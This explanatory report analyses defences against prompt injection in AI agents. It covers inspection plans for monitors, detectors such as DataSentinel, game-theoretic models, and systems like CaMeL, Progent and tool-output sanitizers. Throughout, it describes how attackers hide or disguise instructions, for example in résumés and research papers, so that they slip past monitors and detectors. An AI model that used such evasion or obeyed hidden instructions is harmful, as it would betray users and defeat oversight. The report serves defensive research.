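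The mixture also makes it easier to notice when attackers change their behaviour. While attackers keep favouring one segment, the monitor catches about 31 of every 100 instructions, 23 of them in that segment. If they abandon it, the monitor catches 12 or 13, all elsewhere. A monitor that inspected only that segment would then catch nothing, and its operator might think the attacks had stopped.

Current evidence doesn't justify relying heavily on predictions of where attackers will hide instructions. The surveys show strong habits in how people hide text, but they mostly describe site owners and job applicants, and 68% is a high threshold when attackers can test a monitor. An operator can still use any spare inspections on places where instructions have turned up before, without weakening the guarantee. In the earlier example where the monitor detected only half the instructions in the middle,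 the safe plan needed 1.89 of its two inspections per document, which leaves 0.11 to use this way.

Some hiding habits are quick enough to check for in every document. One of the two résumé scanners built by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues first applies simple rules to find text that is tiny, almost the same colour as the background or otherwise invisible. This takes about 1.1 seconds per résumé and needs no language model. Only about 2% of résumés go on to a model, which reads just the suspicious excerpts. An estimated 86% of the résumés that this scanner flagged contained text hidden to influence the screening. PromptArmor caught only 7 of 100 confirmed cases and Prompt Guard only 5, mainly because they judge the wording and most of the hidden text contained no instructions. An applicant can evade the rules by making the text visible, but then a recruiter might read it.

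## What if the attacker can also defeat the detector through wording?

The inspection plans treat the detection rate d as a fixed property of each segment, but the attacker chooses the instruction's wording as well as its location. *APEX* (2026) points out that an attacker can phrase the instruction as an ordinary part of the task, which defeats a filter on incoming text without changing the instruction's effect.

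Moving the threshold may not solve this. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested two fine-tuned classifiers on harmless texts chosen to be difficult. No threshold kept false alarms on these texts to 10% while maintaining high overall accuracy. The classifiers assigned an injection probability above 0.9 to about a third of the harmless texts they flagged, so raising the threshold enough to let those texts through would also let many attacks through.

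### Choosing the wording and the place together

Suppose the attacker can choose any wording w from some set, and each wording has its own follow rate and detection rate in each segment. If the monitor inspects segment i with probability xᵢ, the attacker's best chance of success there is

max over w of vᵢ(w)(1 − dᵢ(w)xᵢ).

More inspection never raises this maximum, so the equalising rule still applies, but it now uses the rates for whichever wording the attacker would choose in each segment.

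That choice can depend on how often the monitor looks. As an illustration, suppose the agent obeys a blunt instruction 87% of the time and the monitor catches it in 80% of inspections. The agent obeys a disguised version only 60% of the time, but the monitor catches it in just 10% of inspections. The attacker's chances are then:

| How often the monitor inspects the segment | Blunt wording | Disguised wording |
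|---|---|---|
| Never | 87% | 60% |
| 42% of the time | 58% | 57% |
| Half the time | 52% | 57% |
| Always | 17% | 54% |

Inspecting 42% of the time lowers the attacker's best chance from 87% to about 58%, because the blunt wording becomes too risky. Inspecting more often achieves little. So a detector that rarely recognises disguised instructions can still be useful if the disguise makes them less persuasive.

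The operator should measure v and d on the same wordings. Combining the blunt version's follow rate with the disguised version's detection rate would put the attacker's success rate at 83% instead of 57% when the monitor inspects half the time. But disguise may weaken attacks less than in this example, since the attacks that detectors missed in *Confidently Wrong* worked about as well as those they caught.

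### When detection is near zero everywhere

If the attacker finds a wording that is equally persuasive and almost undetectable, the choice of where to look hardly matters. Take the code change in three segments again, with follow rates of 0.53, 0.85 and 0.87 and one inspection. Suppose a new wording lowers the detection rate from 0.8 to 0.1 in every segment. The monitor now ignores the front, and the formula for the other two segments gives

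V = (1/0.1 + 1/0.1 − 1) / (1/0.085 + 1/0.087) = 0.82.

The attacker's success under different plans is:

| Monitor's plan | d = 0.8 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 87% | 87% |
| Always inspect the end | 85% | 85% |
| Inspect each segment equally often | 64% | 84% |
| Best plan | 52% | 82% |
| Inspect all three segments | 17% | 78% |

The best plan beats the fixed rule by 33 percentage points with the better detector, but by only three with the worse one. With the worse detector, even reading everything leaves the attacker with a 78% chance of success. Inspection also becomes harder to justify on cost. Under the earlier assumptions about prices and damage, reading a whole document was worthwhile up to 680 segments, but at d = 0.1 the limit is 85.

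### DataSentinel, a game over wording

Some researchers have studied the case where the attacker can change an instruction's wording but not its location. *CoER* (2026) describes a game in which the attacker controls the text at set points in a task and can adapt each new instruction to what the agent has done so far.

An earlier system, *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), trains a detector in this kind of game. It builds on known-answer detection, in which the monitor asks a language model to repeat a random secret key and ignore the text that follows, then adds the untrusted text. If the model fails to repeat the key, an instruction in the text has probably distracted it, so the monitor flags the text. *DataSentinel* trains this model to be easier to distract, whereas developers usually train models to resist hidden instructions. The aim is for even a subtle instruction to make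 the model fail to repeat the key.

Let R(g, t) be a loss that is small when the detector g repeats the key after reading text t. Let F(f, t) be a loss that is small when the protected model f does what the attacker wants. Training looks for

min over g of { average of max over t of [−R(g, t) − αF(f, t)] + β × average of R(g, t₀) },

where t is poisoned text, t₀ is clean text, and α and β are weights. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who wants the detector to repeat the key and the protected model to obey. The outer minimum represents the defender, who wants the detector to lose the key on poisoned text and repeat it on clean text.

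This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so the training alternates between the attack and the detector. In each of three rounds, a program adapts the attack to the current detector, and 500 small updates then train the detector to catch the adapted attack. Training takes about three hours on one GPU, which costs about $0.90 to rent.

On seven kinds of short language task, the trained detector flagged at most 1% of clean texts and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. Known-answer detection without the training flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of attacks. The researchers also tested attackers who knew everything about the detector except its key. The monitor keeps this key secret, as it does the random draw in an inspection plan. The trained detector missed at most 6% of these attacks when the attacker's task differed from the user's. It missed 87% when both tasks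 were to judge the sentiment of a text, because the attacker can then tip the judgement with text that contains no instruction.

The results on long documents were much worse. Four of DataSentinel's five developers later included it in LongPIBench, where Liu and colleagues found that it flagged 100% of harmless papers, 99% of résumés, 77% of emails and 54% of code changes. On real harmless documents, it flagged 63% to 100%. The model may lose track of the key after reading thousands of tokens of any text. The adversarial training is probably not the cause, since known-answer detection without it flagged every harmless document.

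### Can a detector keep up with new wordings?

Two theoretical models suggest different answers. Wu, Umrawal and Varshney (2025), in *Concealment of Intent*, consider users who disguise harmful requests to a chatbot. The attacker has one of A possible aims and combines it with one of S styles, such as metaphor. The detector has some accuracy on each combination, and these accuracies add up to a fixed capacity c. If all the aims are equally likely, the attacker succeeds at equilibrium with probability

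1 − c/(AS).

The search game gives the same result for a perfect monitor that inspects c of AS equally good hiding places. With 10 aims, 20 styles and a capacity of 5, the monitor inspects 5 of 200 combinations, so the attacker succeeds 97.5% of the time. If the attacker can combine two styles, there are 190 possible pairs, and the success rate rises to 99.7%.

For aims with unequal probabilities p, the paper gives 1 − (c/S)Σp², but this doesn't follow from the assumptions as stated. The defender could do better by using all its capacity on the most common aim. With two aims at 90% and 10%, 10 styles and a capacity of 5, this would limit the attacker to 55%, compared with 59% under the published strategy.

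Wu and colleagues also show that the defender gains by misleading the attacker if c is no greater than S. The defender makes one style look like a weak spot for each aim, then concentrates its capacity there. In the example with 10 equally likely aims, the attacker's success falls from 97.5% to 50%. This works only if the attacker believes the false signals. *APEX* describes defences that deceive attackers by planting decoys that an agent has no reason to touch during normal work. If the agent touches one, an attacker has probably misled it, whatever wording the attacker used.

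In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), the defence improves over time. Testing finds attacks that still work, and each discovery leads to a repair. The model assumes that every working attack has at least a probability ε of discovery in each round, every repair is effective, and later updates never undo it. If there are N possible attacks, the probability that any still works after t rounds is at most

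N(1 − ε)ᵗ.

With 1,000 wordings and ε = 1%, about 990 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of having repaired them all.

The two models differ mainly on whether learning to catch one wording helps with others. Wu and colleagues assume that it uses up capacity needed elsewhere, while Majumdar and Chavan also consider repairs that cover a whole family of attacks. If each round tests one of 1,000 wordings at random and each repair covers only that wording, repairing them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. This falls to about 29 rounds if the wordings form ten equal families and each repair covers a whole family. Most hidden instructions found on the web come from a few templates, which favours the defender, but an attacker who studies the detector can look for a new family.

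New capabilities can also create new attacks. Majumdar and Chavan prove that if the set of attacks keeps growing, for example because agents read longer texts, the defence can eventually cover each attack and still leave some attack uncovered at every moment.

The second part of their paper is a Stackelberg game. The defender invests in finding weaknesses at rate m and repairing successful attacks at rate μ. The attacker sees these rates and decides how much effort to spend. The attacker gives up if

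mμ ≥ θ,

where θ is higher when attacks are more profitable, easier to discover or less costly to attempt. Otherwise, the attacker gets in with probability 1 − √(mμ/θ). For example, if θ = 4 and both rates are 1, the probability is 50%. Doubling one rate lowers it to 29%, and doubling both deters the attacker completely.

Majumdar and Chavan show that deterring attacks isn't always worth the money. For a fixed repair rate, the best extra investment in discovery may be nothing, enough to reduce attacks, or exactly enough to deter them, depending on the price. Their numerical examples use invented values. The benefit of fast repair also depends on the attacker earning money for as long as a weakness stays open. An agent can forward a mailbox in seconds, so repairing the weakness an hour later would be too late to stop that theft, though it may prevent the next one.

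### Limiting what the agent may do

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that adaptive attacks have broken many published defences that looked nearly perfect on fixed tests. The paper compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which attackers enter database commands into ordinary web forms. Developers prevented SQL injection by fixing the structure of each command before adding the user's data, which was more reliable than trying to recognise malicious input. Language models don't reliably separate commands from data, so the paper argues that software outside the model should enforce the separation.

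CaMeL, a system introduced in 2025, does this with two language models. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, one model turns the user's request into a Python program that sets out the steps. The other reads untrusted content but can't change those steps. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that the software running the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against security rules. An instruction hidden in an email might corrupt the summary of that email, but it can't add a payment to the plan.

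With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. The drop in completed tasks can be much larger with older models, as the GPT-4o results below show, so part of it may disappear as models get better at planning.

Other systems restrict the agent's permissions. Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and attacks adapted to Progent succeeded no more often, at 2.6%. The adapted text was probably less persuasive to the agent, the same trade-off as in the example with two wordings. The test used only one kind of adaptive attack, so a stronger attacker might succeed more often.

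With the protection, tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the system made about 15 times as many model calls. Restrictions also depend on someone choosing the right rules. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the guarantees depend on policies specified beforehand, and *APEX* argues that no fixed set of rules can cover open-ended tasks. The rules must be strict enough to stop attacks but loose enough to let the agent do what the user wanted.

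Isolating the agent without restricting its permissions achieves little. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) ran an agent inside seL4, a small operating-system kernel that can strictly limit what each program may access. When the agent could use every function, 48% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52% in the ordinary setup. The paper uses this result as a baseline because the protection is supposed to come from giving the agent only the functions its task requires.

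### Filters at the tool boundary

A simpler approach is to put filters between the agent and its tools. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested two. A "sanitizer" rewrites every tool result to remove suspicious instructions before the agent reads it. A "minimizer" removes private information that a tool doesn't need from the agent's requests. They report these AgentDojo results for GPT-4o, with CaMeL's figures taken from earlier work:

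| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 83% | 50% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 54% | 55% |
| Minimizer | 18% | 70% | 50% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 74% | 69% |
| Both filters | 0% | 58% | 59% |

The sanitizer stopped every attack and preserved more useful work than CaMeL. It may have caused less of the remaining loss of useful work than the table suggests. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that the agent repeatedly failed with the sanitizer on, and found that the sanitizer had removed something necessary in only two.

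But the sanitizer can only remove an instruction it recognises. It inspects every segment, so an attacker gains nothing by hiding the instruction in a neglected place but can still gain by wording it better. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues adapted attacks to the sanitizer, it performed noticeably worse, although it held up better than PromptArmor. They conclude that the perfect score was due as much to weak attacks in existing benchmarks as to the defence itself.

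### How these defences change the game

Limits on the agent's actions lower the follow rate v, because an instruction that the agent can't carry out fails even if the monitor misses it. In the code change with d = 0.1, the attacker succeeds 82% of the time against the best inspection plan. If permissions blocked three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise work, whichever segment they came from, this rate would fall to 20%. Raising the detection rate d to 0.8 instead would lower it only to 52%, and doing both would lower it to 13%.

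The minimizer mainly reduces harm. If the agent sends a stranger a message with the private data removed, the attack has partly succeeded but does less damage.

These defences protect against some goals much better than others, and an attacker may switch to a goal the defences don't cover. Suppose a fraudulent payment does $1,000 of damage, a misleading summary does $20, and the agent follows either instruction 85% of the time. The expected harm per attempt is $850 for the payment and $17 for the summary. If permissions cut the follow rate for payments to 1%, the expected harm per payment attempt falls to $10, and the misleading summary becomes the greater risk. The monitor should then move inspections towards documents that people rely on for decisions, even if nothing in them could trigger a payment.

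### Why keep inspecting?

Restrictions on actions don't stop attacks that only change what the agent writes. CaMeL's guarantees explicitly exclude these attacks. The hidden messages in research papers are an example, because an AI reviewer needs no special permission to write a favourable review. Inspection can still catch such a message, but the sentiment test shows that an attacker may be able to influence a judgement without giving an instruction.

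Some tasks also require the agent to act on untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting to the calendar, the email has to influence the action. A system can ask the user to approve each action, but people who see too many requests tend to approve them without checking. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem for defences that control actions. A monitor could inspect the text behind each request and show the user anything suspicious before they decide.

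The separation between trusted and untrusted text can also fail. If a user pastes a stranger's message into a request, the system will treat it as the user's own words. The CaMeL paper also identifies ways for information to leak indirectly, such as through the errors a program produces. Inspection may stop some attacks that exploit these gaps.

Liu and colleagues defend detection on similar grounds in the DataSentinel paper. They argue that more than a decade of research has failed to make AI models perfectly robust, so a detector can complement a model that resists only some attacks. This is a good reason to keep a detector that catches attacks the other defences miss, but it doesn't justify one that flags every long document, since the operator would have to ignore its alarms or stop using the agent.
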